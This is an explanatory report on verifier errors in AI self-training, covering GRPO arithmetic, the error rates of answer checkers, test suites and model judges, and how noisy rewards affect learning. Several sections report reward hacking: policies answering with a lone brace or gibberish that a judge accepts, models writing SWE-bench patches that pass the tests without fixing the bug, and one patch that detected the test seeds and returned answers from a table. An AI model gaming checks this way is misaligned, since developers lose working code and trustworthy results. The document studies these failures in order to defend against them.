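# Verifier robustness as a safety requirement for AI self-training

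## What is a verifier, and why does self-training depend on it?

A verifier is an automated checker that accepts or rejects an AI model's output. It can be a short program that compares an answer with an answer key, a suite of software tests, a proof checker, or a second model that evaluates the output. Verifiers matter most in self-training, where a model learns from its own outputs and the verifier determines which of them training reinforces.

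Developers turned to self-training partly because human demonstrations are expensive. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model of the same name, adds that demonstrations limit a model to the level of the people who wrote them. In self-training, people don't write the solutions or read most of them. Only the verifier checks whether an answer is correct, and nothing later in the loop corrects its mistakes. An earlier DeepSeek paper, *DeepSeekMath* (2024), observed that training algorithms rely fully on the reward they receive, and that about 20% of the labels were wrong even in PRM800K, a dataset of reasoning steps carefully graded by trained annotators.

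The amount of work that depends on automated checks is growing quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In one recurring test, Claude speeds up the code that trains a small model, subject to fixed correctness checks. The average speedup rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026; a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. The company warns against reading these multiples as real-world training speedups. Human review of code has become a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge. Most of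 this is not self-training in the strict sense, but it depends on the same kind of check. Models have also begun to write the checks, with mixed results so far. In *VerifierBench* (2026), the best of 19 models scored 62.1, and none came close to perfect agreement with the correct verdicts.

### Two training loops

Rejection sampling is the simpler way to train on verified outputs:

1. The model generates one or more outputs for each question in a training set.
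2. The verifier checks every output, and the developers discard the rejected ones.
3. The developers fine-tune the model on the accepted outputs, which makes similar outputs more likely.
4. The updated model generates new outputs, and the loop repeats.

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) tested an early version of self-training on a model with 6 billion parameters. The model wrote out its reasoning for each question, and the researchers kept the reasoning for training if the final answer matched the answer key. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the trained model scored 72.5%, about the same as a model 30 times larger that had been trained to answer directly (73.0%). Because the check covered only the final answer and each question had five options, a blind guess would pass one time in five, and the reasoning attached to it would enter the training set.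 *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version that draws several outputs per question and keeps training the current model, whereas STaR restarted from the original model in each round.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the verdict as a reward instead of a filter. Its most common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. Reinforcement learning calls the model in training the policy and treats it as a probability distribution over outputs. For each question, GRPO takes four steps:

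1. The policy generates a group of *G* outputs.
2. The verifier gives each output a reward *r*, typically 1 if it accepts the output and 0 if it rejects it.
3. The algorithm normalises the rewards within the group, which gives each output a score called its advantage.
4. An update raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others. A clipping rule limits the size of the update, and a penalty discourages drift away from a reference copy of the model.

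The advantage of output *i* is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the verifier accepts 4 outputs out of 16. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each accepted output gets an advantage of +1.73 and each rejected one gets −0.58. If the verifier accepts only 1 of the 16, that output gets +3.87 and the other fifteen get −0.26 each. GRPO therefore reinforces accepted outputs most strongly when they are rare. This is useful if the output is correct but harmful if the verifier accepted it by mistake. If all 16 outputs receive the same verdict, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing.

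*DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a version that learned by reinforcement alone, for 10,400 steps. Each step used 16 outputs for each of 32 questions, which makes more than five million outputs to check over the whole run. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a US high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

Rejection sampling and GRPO both make the outputs a verifier accepts more likely, whether or not they are correct, but they treat rejected outputs differently. Rejection sampling ignores them, so if the verifier wrongly rejects a correct output, training loses one example. GRPO makes them less likely, so the same mistake pushes the policy away from a correct output. The difference in final results can be small. Xiong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model both ways, and it averaged 52.3% on three mathematics benchmarks with plain rejection sampling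 and 56.3% with GRPO. Two technical refinements raised the rejection sampling average to 56.1%.

### What verifiers check, and how they err

An answer checker extracts the final answer from an output and compares it with a reference. Math-Verify, the open-source program that Xiong and colleagues used, does this for mathematics. An answer checker needs rules of equivalence because 1/2 and 0.5 are the same number but different strings. A test suite runs code written by the model. The HumanEval benchmark, for example, includes unit tests that try a program on sample inputs. A model judge is a language model that reads the output, usually beside a reference answer, and gives a verdict. xVerify is a small model fine-tuned for this job. A proof checker such as Lean checks that each step of a formal proof follows from the rules of logic.

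*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) notes that a proof is valid if it passes a proof checker, whereas unit tests and model judges can pass wrong work. But a valid proof may establish a formal statement that does not capture the intended problem, as *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) points out. This difference between what a verifier checks and what its designers want is called the specification gap. STaR had one too, since its designers wanted sound reasoning but checked final answers.

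A verifier can make two kinds of error under the standard its designers set. It can accept a wrong output, which is a false positive, or reject a correct one, which is a false negative. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs it accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct outputs it rejects. Youden's index, *J*, is one minus the sum of these rates. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for a coin toss.

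In training, *J* determines how much a policy's average reward changes when it makes fewer errors. If a share *p* of the policy's outputs is wrong, *Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives the average reward as (1 − false-negative rate) − *J* × *p*. If the share of wrong outputs falls by ten percentage points, the average reward rises by 10 × *J* points. The same improvement leaves the reward unchanged if *J* is 0 and lowers it if *J* is negative.

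A developer who wants to know how clean the training data are needs another quantity, precision, which is the share of accepted outputs that are correct. (Some papers use "false-positive rate" for the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, which is one minus precision. The two figures can lie far apart.)

### Why harder tasks need stricter verifiers

Precision depends on the policy as well as on the verifier. Take a verifier with a false-positive rate of 5% and a false-negative rate of 10%, so that *J* is 0.85, and let it check 10,000 outputs from policies of different ability:

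| Share of outputs that are correct | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |

The verifier has the same error rates in every row, but the share of wrong outputs changes. When nearly all outputs are wrong, the verifier accepts more wrong outputs than correct ones, even though it accepts only 5% of the wrong ones and 90% of the correct ones. If the policy is right 1% of the time, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.45% to bring precision back to 67%. Eliminating false negatives would raise precision only from 15% to 17%. Harder tasks therefore require verifiers with lower false-positive rates. This is especially important for self-training, because developers use it to train models on problems the models mostly fail.

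The arithmetic assumes that a verifier's error rates stay the same as problems get harder, which may not be true. But the available measurements are consistent with its conclusion. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) grouped mathematics problems by how many attempts a model needed before the verifier's verdicts were mixed, then had human experts re-mark a sample of the accepted outputs. The share of these outputs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), false positives also became more common on harder benchmarks.

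Stroebl and colleagues tested the effect on code. They drew at least 200 programs per model for each HumanEval task, kept those that passed the original tests, and ran them through a much larger hidden test suite. The less accurate a model was on a single attempt, the more often its passing programs were wrong. Extra attempts did not help, because each newly accepted program carries the same risk of being wrong. Even with unlimited attempts, some of the weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o. Base rates alone would produce this pattern, but the researchers suspect that weaker models also write fragile programs that happen to pass because of gaps in the tests. They found that tasks with poor tests accounted for much of the effect.

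Filtering can still be useful when precision is low. In the bottom row of the table, correct answers are 15 times as common in the accepted set as in the raw outputs. Whether further rounds of training would make them even more common in the accepted set depends on how the verifier's errors change as the policy changes.

### Random errors, systematic errors and staying on track

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) distinguishes two kinds of verifier error. A random error depends only on whether the output is correct. For example, a verifier that accepts a randomly chosen 5% of wrong outputs makes random errors. A systematic error depends on other features of the question or the output. An answer checker that rejects correct answers in an unusual format makes systematic errors, and so does a judge that accepts anything containing a certain word.

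Random errors occur at a constant rate during training, but the rate of systematic errors can change because training changes how often the policy produces the feature that triggers them. A false positive is exploitable if the policy produces the triggering feature often enough for the reward to reinforce it. The policy can then earn reward by satisfying the verifier without doing the intended task, which is known as reward hacking.

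Detecting this requires an oracle, a trusted ground-truth check, because the verifier's own scores do not show it. Oracles are usually too resource-intensive for routine training, or unavailable. Egashira and colleagues therefore track both the average verifier reward, which training optimises, and the average oracle reward, which measures the policy's true performance. Self-training is on track when the oracle reward does not fall as the verifier reward rises. This is a weak condition because it excludes only runs in which more optimisation makes the model worse, so a stalled run can still satisfy it.

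In practice, researchers use a stand-in for the oracle. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint and had GPT-4o grade the policy's answers against the answer key. On a separate sample, GPT-4o's grades agreed closely with those of human annotators (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is complete agreement). For tasks with neither an answer key nor a trusted grader, developers have no comparable way to tell whether training is still improving the policy's answers.

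### Accuracy is not robustness

The usual way to rate a verifier is to label a sample of outputs and count how many verdicts are right. This measures accuracy on a fixed sample. Robustness is the ability to keep giving right verdicts while a policy trains against the verifier. The two can diverge because training shifts the outputs towards whatever the verifier accepts. A flaw that affects one output in 10,000 barely changes measured accuracy. But if the policy produces one such output in a group of 16 and the verifier accepts no others, GRPO gives it an advantage of +3.87, as in the earlier example, and that output becomes more common.

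Huang and colleagues found such a divergence. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter judge to grade mathematics answers and tested it on a fixed set of answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. Fine-tuning raised the judge's precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and the share of correct answers it accepted from 0.49 to 0.62. They then trained policies with GRPO, using either the original or the fine-tuned judge to recheck answers the rule-based checker rejected. With the original judge, the policy averaged 57.3% on six benchmarks. With the more accurate judge, its best average was 55.6%, hardly better than the 55.0% achieved with the rule-based checker alone. About 450 steps into that run, the verifier reward rose sharply, and the oracle reward later fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single character, such as an opening brace, or with long gibberish, and the judge accepted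 both.

A verifier can be more accurate without being more fragile. A 3-billion-parameter version of xVerify was more accurate than either judge on the same fixed set, and its reward stayed within 0.004 of the oracle's throughout training. But a training run without exploitation does not show that a verifier is robust. When Huang and colleagues attacked the original judge directly, it accepted answers made of empty symbols 23.6% of the time, although the policy had never exploited this in training. They hypothesize that the policy was too weak to do so. If they are right, a verifier that holds up against one model may still fail against a stronger one.

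## How often do current verifiers err, and in which direction?

Most kinds of verifier err mainly in one direction. When answer checkers err, they mostly reject correct answers, while test suites and model judges mostly err by accepting wrong work. The percentages from the audits behind this pattern are often not comparable, because some are shares of wrong outputs and others are shares of accepted outputs or of tasks.

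### Answer checkers

*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) presents a way to audit answer checkers without labelling any outputs. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers to mathematics problems in ways that cannot change their value, such as adding a full stop or turning a fraction into a decimal, so any rejection of a rewrite is a false negative. Four checker configurations, each scored only on the types of rewrite within its stated scope, accepted 95.2%, 87.3%, 79.9% and 53.8%. The two lowest figures come from the same program, Math-Verify, under different settings. Under its default setting, whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures. The checker that accepted 87.3% never gave a wrong verdict on a rewrite, but it returned no verdict on the rest.

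These percentages are not error rates on real outputs, because models don't produce every kind of rewrite equally often. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) audited real outputs in *TinyV*. A 7-billion-parameter model answered more than 250,000 mathematics problems four times each, and a rule-based checker rejected 226,000 of the responses that gave an answer in the required format. Two language models re-marked the rejected responses and agreed that 87,000 of them (38.5%) were correct. The researchers checked 200 of these by hand and found 199 correct. The most common causes of wrongful rejections were words in the answer, formatting, and differences of notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality.

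The 38.5% is the share of rejections that were mistaken, not the false-negative rate. The model gave about a million responses, of which the checker accepted at most 774,000 correct ones, so its false-negative rate was at least about 10%. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar figure from Cai and colleagues, who found that a rule-based checker had 10.4% false negatives and no false positives on the MATH-500 benchmark.

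Answer checkers sometimes accept wrong answers. One of the four that Xin tested treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than 0.01%. When an answer was off by one, it rejected the answer if the reference was below 10,000 and accepted it otherwise. Its average false-positive rate on these answers, 16.0%, therefore depends only on how many of the sample's references were 10,000 or more. Checkers can also misread answers. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a checker that dropped the exponent from *a*² while parsing it, and two others with comparatively high rates of both false positives and false negatives.

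### Wrong reference answers

A checker that compares answers perfectly still errs if the reference answer is wrong. It rejects correct outputs and accepts those that repeat the mistake. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) found defects in 18 of the 164 reference solutions in HumanEval (11%). Ten had faulty logic, five mishandled unusual inputs and three were too slow. One solution, which validates dates, rejects 31 December because it is missing a pair of brackets, a bug that none of the original tests exposed.

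Mathematics and database datasets have similar problems. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that built a deliberately noisy training set from a model's answers that had been marked wrong. Of these answers, 16.4% were correct but had been marked wrong because the references were incomplete or the equivalence check had failed. The same study found annotation errors in 62% of a sample of database-query tasks.

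Reference answers that a program generates also need checking. *VeRA* (2026) describes a system that produces variants of mathematics problems with their answers. Experts passed 1,733 of 2,299 harder variants at first review, and another 454 after repairs.

### Test suites

Liu and colleagues extended HumanEval from an average of 9.6 tests per task to 764 and re-ran programs from 26 models. Almost every model's score fell. GPT-4 passed 145 of the 164 tasks with the original tests and 125 with the extended ones. By the stricter standard, the original tests had accepted 20 wrong programs, which is 14% of the GPT-4 programs they accepted and about half of the 39 wrong programs GPT-4 wrote.

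The same tests were much better at catching a weaker model's mistakes. CodeGen-2B wrote 130 wrong programs, and the original tests accepted 6, a false-positive rate of 5% compared with 51% for GPT-4. Precision was almost the same for both models, at 85% and 86%. The tests probably caught more of the weaker model's mistakes because a weak model's programs fail on ordinary inputs, while a strong model's remaining bugs appear only in unusual cases that a short test suite misses. If so, a test suite's false-positive rate can rise as the policy improves, though these samples are small.

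Longer test suites also make mistakes. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied MBPP, a set of short Python tasks with about three tests each. Zhang sampled programs from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and ran them on about a hundred extra tests per task. Of the programs that passed the original tests, 15.3% failed the extra ones. Zhang then trained the model and audited all 2,821 cases from training in which a program passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Only 47.6% of these programs were verifiably wrong (95% interval 36% to 61%). Many of the others failed because the extra tests rejected correct code, used invalid inputs or required an arbitrary convention, or because of a time limit. If the same proportion applied before training, about 7% of the accepted programs in the first sample were wrong, not 15%.

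An attacker can find errors that ordinary sampling misses. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark in which models repair real bugs in open-source software. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had models write patches for 49 of its tasks that would pass the tests without fixing the bug. A task counted as hackable if a passing patch behaved differently from the reference patch when Rajan ran both. Claude Sonnet 4 hacked 22.4% of the tasks. The stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 hacked 57.8%, averaged over three runs. (The first version of the paper put the Sonnet 4 figure at 28.6%, which other papers still cite as 28.5%. Three of the 14 tasks behind it turned out to pass only with the genuine fix.)

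Two features of the experiment push these figures up. A patch can differ from the reference and still be valid. On inputs that the bug report describes, the rates were only 8.2% and 21.8%. The attackers also saw the first 30 lines of the reference patch. Without those lines, Sonnet 5.5 hacked 32.0% of the tasks.

The figures above are shares of tasks for which a model can find a bad patch that passes. Models trying to solve the task submit such patches less often. Rajan examined 873 patches from a public training set that had passed their tests but differed from the reference fix, and a model reviewer judged 6.9% of them wrong. One of those patches detected the random seeds used in the tests and returned answers from a table. In two other training sets, the share judged wrong was 5.4% and 2.3%. No person labelled any of these cases, and a second model that reviewed the first set marked more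 patches as wrong.

Tests written by models tend to err in the other direction, by rejecting correct solutions. When Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write new tests to block the bad patches, 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result (61.9%) failed on the reference patch. Some had a wrong import path, and others asserted the opposite of the documented behaviour. The benchmark's own tests can also be too strict. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit that found that the tests for at least 59.4% of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks rejected correct solutions.

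### Model judges and rubric judges

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) measured three reward models, which are language models trained to score outputs, and counted a score above a cutoff as acceptance. The table adds the two verifiers that Cai and colleagues measured on MATH-500, as Gupta and Joshi report them, and gives Youden's index *J* for all five.

| Verifier | Tested on | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | *J* |
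|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | MATH-500 (mathematics) | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language-model judge | MATH-500 (mathematics) | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | GSM8K (mathematics) | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM-Mistral-Data | GSM8K (mathematics) | 21.6% | 32.4% | 0.46 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | APPS (code) | 53% | 23.3% | 0.24 |

The language-model judge accepted a third of wrong answers, and RM-Mistral-7B accepted more than half of wrong programs. AceMath-7B-RM accepts almost no wrong answers but rejects two in five correct ones. Its *J* is close to the judge's, so *J* alone does not show whether a verifier errs more by accepting wrong answers or by rejecting correct ones. El Mansouri and colleagues made the wrong answers by altering correct ones, either changing numbers or inserting bugs, and a model's own mistakes may be easier or harder to spot. None of these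 rates covers responses designed to fool the verifier, although some judges accept a response that is just a single colon.

A rubric judge marks a response against a list of criteria, such as whether a medical answer mentions a particular risk. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared five rubric judges with the majority vote of three stronger models, on responses to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science questions. All five judges wrongly credited criteria more often than they wrongly denied them:

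| Judge | Medical: wrongly credited | Medical: wrongly denied | Science: wrongly credited | Science: wrongly denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 3.0% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0% | 4.5% | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

These figures are shares of all judgments, although the paper calls them false-positive and false-negative rates. A false-positive rate is the share of unmet criteria that the verifier marks as met, so the true rates are higher. For instance, if responses failed half the science criteria, GPT-4o-mini's false-positive rate on science would be about 40%.

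Mahmoud and colleagues also classified 53,447 wrongly credited criteria from their training runs. In 36.0% of cases the criterion had several parts and the response met only some of them. In 34.6% the judge gave credit for something the response had not stated, and in 29.4% it accepted a related claim or a mention of the right topic. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions.

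Close cases are difficult even for widely used judges. On the hard subset of *RubricEval* (2026), a benchmark of 3,486 judgments about whether responses followed instructions, GPT-4o scored 55.97%. Gupta and Joshi report that 18 judges scored between 55.65% and 84.81% on a measure where guessing scores 50%.

### Why verifiers lean one way

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of error depends on what a verifier checks and who built it, not on whether it is a rule, a test suite or a model. Much of the pattern comes from cases the verifier's author did not foresee. An answer checker accepts an output only if it finds a match, so it rejects right answers written in an unforeseen way. Programs with unforeseen bugs get past a test suite because it rejects only those that fail a test.

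The exceptions fit this explanation. A numerical tolerance lets an answer checker accept inexact matches, and the checker with the 0.01% tolerance accepted wrong answers. A test that requires one particular implementation rejects other valid solutions. The direction of a reward model's errors depends partly on the cutoff, since raising it reduces false positives and increases false negatives.

It matters who wrote a test because developers usually run a benchmark's tests against the reference solution, which exposes any test that rejects it. A test a model has just written has not had this check, so it may rest on a misreading of the code. Running it on the reference solution catches many such mistakes, but it doesn't expose tests that are too weak. In Rajan's experiments, 16 of the tests that a model judge had approved passed on both the reference patch and the bad patch they were meant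 to block.

### What an audit on a fixed sample can miss

A verifier's error rate depends on the outputs it is tested on. The HumanEval tests had very different false-positive rates on programs by GPT-4 and by CodeGen-2B, and the share of hackable SWE-bench tasks more than doubled with a stronger attacker. Gupta and Joshi point out that almost all published rates were measured on fixed sets of outputs, not on outputs from a policy in training.

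Sample size also limits the evidence. Experts who reviewed 209 newly generated problems for *VeRA* found no errors, but at 95% confidence this only rules out an error rate above 1.4%. That bound holds only if the problems are independent, and variants from the same family share a program that computes their answers, so one bug can make them all wrong. Counting each of the 149 families once raises the bound to 2.0%.

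Even large audits can miss rare flaws. The verifier in *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) compares the results of scientific computing tasks with reference outputs. In 1,200 audit cases, it made three false acceptances and six false rejections. But an audit of that size has only about an 11% chance of catching a flaw that affects one output in 10,000. Such a flaw would occur about 500 times in R1-Zero's five million training outputs, even if training did not make it more common.

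## How much error can training tolerate when the model cannot exploit it?

Training can tolerate a lot of random error. If a verifier accepts correct outputs more often than wrong ones, the policy usually still improves, but more slowly. Training tolerates less error when the verifier makes the same mistake every time it checks a particular question, for instance because the answer key is wrong. Errors that a policy can learn to trigger are a separate and more serious problem.

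### How random errors set the direction of learning

*Rate or Fate?* derives an equation for GRPO training with a verifier that makes random errors. It treats each question separately. If the policy answers a question wrongly with probability *p*, then *p* changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta \, \frac{J}{\sigma(p)} \, p^2(1-p)^2$$

where *η* is the learning rate and *σ*(*p*) is the standard deviation of the rewards. The derivation takes three steps:

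1. On average, a correct output earns *J* more reward than a wrong one, because *J* is the difference between the shares of correct and wrong outputs that the verifier accepts. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, so the average advantages of correct and wrong outputs differ by *J*/*σ*(*p*).
2. Training adjusts a score, called a logit, that determines *p*. GRPO learns by comparing correct outputs with wrong ones, so it needs some of each. The average change in the score is therefore proportional to −*p*(1 − *p*) × *J*/*σ*(*p*), which is zero if the outputs are all correct or all wrong.
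3. A small change in the score changes *p* by *p*(1 − *p*) times as much. The effect is largest when *p* is one half and vanishes near 0 and 1. Multiplying this factor by the result of step 2 gives the equation.

The standard deviation of the rewards, *σ*(*p*), depends on the verifier's error rates. The average reward *q* is, as before, (1 − false-negative rate) − *J* × *p*. Because every reward is 0 or 1, *σ*(*p*) is the square root of *q*(1 − *q*). This is small when the verifier gives nearly all outputs the same verdict, and dividing by it then makes the updates larger.

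Every factor except *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* decides the outcome:

- If *J* is positive, *p* falls towards 0 and the policy learns.
- If *J* is zero, *p* has no tendency to move in either direction.
- If *J* is negative, *p* rises towards 1 and the policy learns to be wrong.

Take two verifiers and a question that the policy gets right half the time:

| | *J* = 0.7 | *J* = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
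| False-positive rate | 20% | 60% |
| False-negative rate | 10% | 50% |
| Share of outputs accepted at the start | 55% | 55% |
| Average advantage of a correct output | +0.70 | −0.10 |
| Average advantage of a wrong output | −0.70 | +0.10 |
| Rate of change of *p* | −0.088*η* | +0.013*η* |

With a perfect verifier, the rate would be −0.125*η*, so the verifier with a *J* of 0.7 trains the policy at about 70% of full speed. The verifier with a *J* of −0.1 moves the policy in the wrong direction at about 10% of full speed.

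At the start, both verifiers accept the same share of outputs. That share then rises in both runs, towards 90% as the first policy stops making mistakes and towards 60% as the second stops giving correct answers. A developer who watched only the verifier reward would see improvement in both.

### When slower learning means a worse model

*Rate or Fate?* concludes that random errors change how fast a policy learns but not where it ends up, provided *J* is positive. Halving *J* roughly doubles the training needed. This conclusion depends on conditions that real training often doesn't meet.

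One condition is that training continues indefinitely. With a fixed budget, a policy that learns more slowly is worse when training stops. The delay also grows towards the end of training. With a perfect verifier, the remaining error eventually falls in inverse proportion to the square of training time, so cutting it to a tenth takes about 3.2 times as long. If the verifier has any false negatives, the error falls only in inverse proportion to training time, and the same improvement takes ten times as long. The difference arises because GRPO divides by *σ*(*p*), the standard deviation of the rewards. Under a perfect verifier, the rewards of a nearly perfect policy hardly vary, so this division magnifies the few remaining mistakes. False negatives keep the rewards varying, which limits the magnification.

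Another condition is that nothing limits how far the policy can move from the reference model. Many developers add a KL penalty, which discourages such movement. The policy then settles where the reward and the penalty balance. If *J* is positive, the policy ends up better than the reference model but never perfect, and the lower *J* is, the less it improves. Under a strong penalty, the verifier with a *J* of 0.7 would produce only about 70% of a perfect verifier's improvement on a question the reference model gets right half the time, however long training lasts. If *J* is negative, the same penalty limits how much worse the policy gets.

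The equation also assumes small updates and describes the average over many outputs. With small groups, individual updates deviate from that average by chance. The policy must already give some correct answers, since GRPO cannot reinforce an answer that never appears. *J* must also stay positive. If the error rates change during training, the equation still gives the direction at each moment, but *J* could go from positive to negative.

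### Experiments with random errors

The experiments in *Rate or Fate?* used Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, and 10,239 Python problems. The researchers reversed test verdicts at random and applied no KL penalty. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of 594 problems on its first attempt. The table shows its accuracy after 1,410 training steps, averaged over five runs per setting:

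| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | *J* | Accuracy | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The direction of change matches the sign of *J*, but the runs were too short to show whether the policies trained with errors would eventually catch up. The collapse in the last row was much faster than the equation predicts for a *J* so close to zero. A possible cause is that the failing policy wrote longer answers. Answers over the length limit score zero even if they were heading for a correct result, which would lower *J* further.

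In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reported even greater tolerance in mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO, the algorithm GRPO builds on, and reversed all the verdicts for randomly chosen questions. When they did this for 40% of questions, *J* was only 0.2, but accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without errors. Training failed at 50%, where *J* is zero.

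A second experiment in the same paper suggests that these numbers overstate how much the noisy verifier contributed. Lv and colleagues replaced the answer check with a reward for 40 stock phrases, such as "First I need to", and the model still peaked at 70.21%. Its score later fell because it kept reconsidering its answers until it ran out of space. Checking answers therefore added only 5.6 points over a reward that ignored correctness, and only about 1.8 points when rewards were reversed on 40% of questions. Most of the improvement from 5% came from abilities the model already had. Models with weaker reasoning have less existing ability to draw on. Gupta and Joshi note that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same study when rewards were reversed on 30% of questions, although *J* was still 0.4.

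Some Qwen models improve even when *J* is zero. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which entirely random rewards raised the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, against 29.1 points with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause. GRPO's clipping rule may amplify habits the model already has, or the model may have seen the benchmark before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a benchmark the Qwen model could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Results from Qwen models on older mathematics benchmarks are therefore weak evidence about how much verifier error training can tolerate.

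In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python tasks from MBPP rather than on mathematics. Each time a task came up, there was a fixed probability that they would reverse all the test results for the whole group of outputs. Without errors, the model averaged 0.890 on the validation tasks, where 1 means that every program passes every test. It stayed within 1 point (0.01) of this score at the error rates tested up to 20%, lost about 2 points at 30% and lost much more at 40% and above. The validation set had only 90 tasks, and at a 20% error rate the 95% interval for the change in score runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Despite the paper's title, Plesner and colleagues do not claim a general threshold below which errors are harmless. The errors never affected the penalty for answers without a code block, so part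 of the improvement from training may reflect better formatting.

The arrangement of the errors mattered as well as their rate. At a 10% error rate, reversing whole groups lowered the model's best score by about 1 point. Reversing all the test results of single outputs lowered it by 3.6 points, and reversing single test results lowered it by 4.6. Most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs. Lv and colleagues had assumed the opposite, that errors on single outputs would do little harm.

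GRPO's arithmetic may explain why whole-group errors are milder than errors on single outputs. Reversing every reward in a group flips the sign of every advantage. If this happens to 10% of groups, nine updates in ten point the right way and one points the wrong way, which leaves 80% of the signal on average. If all the outputs in a group are correct, reversing their rewards changes nothing, because the rewards are still equal. But if the verifier wrongly rejects one of eight correct outputs, that output gets an advantage of −2.65 and the policy moves away from it.

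Results also vary with training settings. According to Gupta and Joshi, El Mansouri and colleagues found that random errors lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. They trained for a fixed number of passes through the data, with a KL penalty and without GRPO's usual clipping. In a short test, restoring the clipping recovered about 6 points.

### When the same answers stay wrong

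In these experiments, a question that received a wrong verdict could receive a right one the next time, but real verifiers often repeat their mistakes. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that randomly reversing verdicts is a poor model of real errors because a rule-based checker with a wrong answer key gives the same wrong verdict every time.

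In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems whose answer keys came from the model's own mistakes. After removing answers that were actually correct, they had 12,769 problems with wrong keys, which they mixed with correctly labelled ones in different proportions. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong keys rose. Averaged over five benchmarks, it was 1.5 points lower than with clean training when 10% of the keys were wrong, and 9.8 points lower when all of them were. With every key wrong, the model did about as well as one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. When it had several attempts at each problem, it solved fewer problems than before training.

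Genuine human errors had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang corrected the faulty answers in a sample of 600 database-query tasks and trained five models on both versions. The models trained on the original answers scored 5% to 12% lower.

The *J* analysis, applied to each question separately, explains much of the contrast with random errors. Suppose a policy gives the correct answer 40% of the time, one particular wrong answer 30% of the time and other wrong answers the remaining 30%. If the answer key contains that particular wrong answer, the verifier rejects every correct output and accepts half of the wrong ones, so *J* on this question is −0.5. If 40% of the training questions are like this and the rest have correct keys, the average *J* is still 0.4, but training makes the policy worse on those questions. Random reversals at a rate of 40% give every question a *J* of 0.2. These random errors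 average out with more training, whereas each pass over a wrong key reinforces the same wrong answer.

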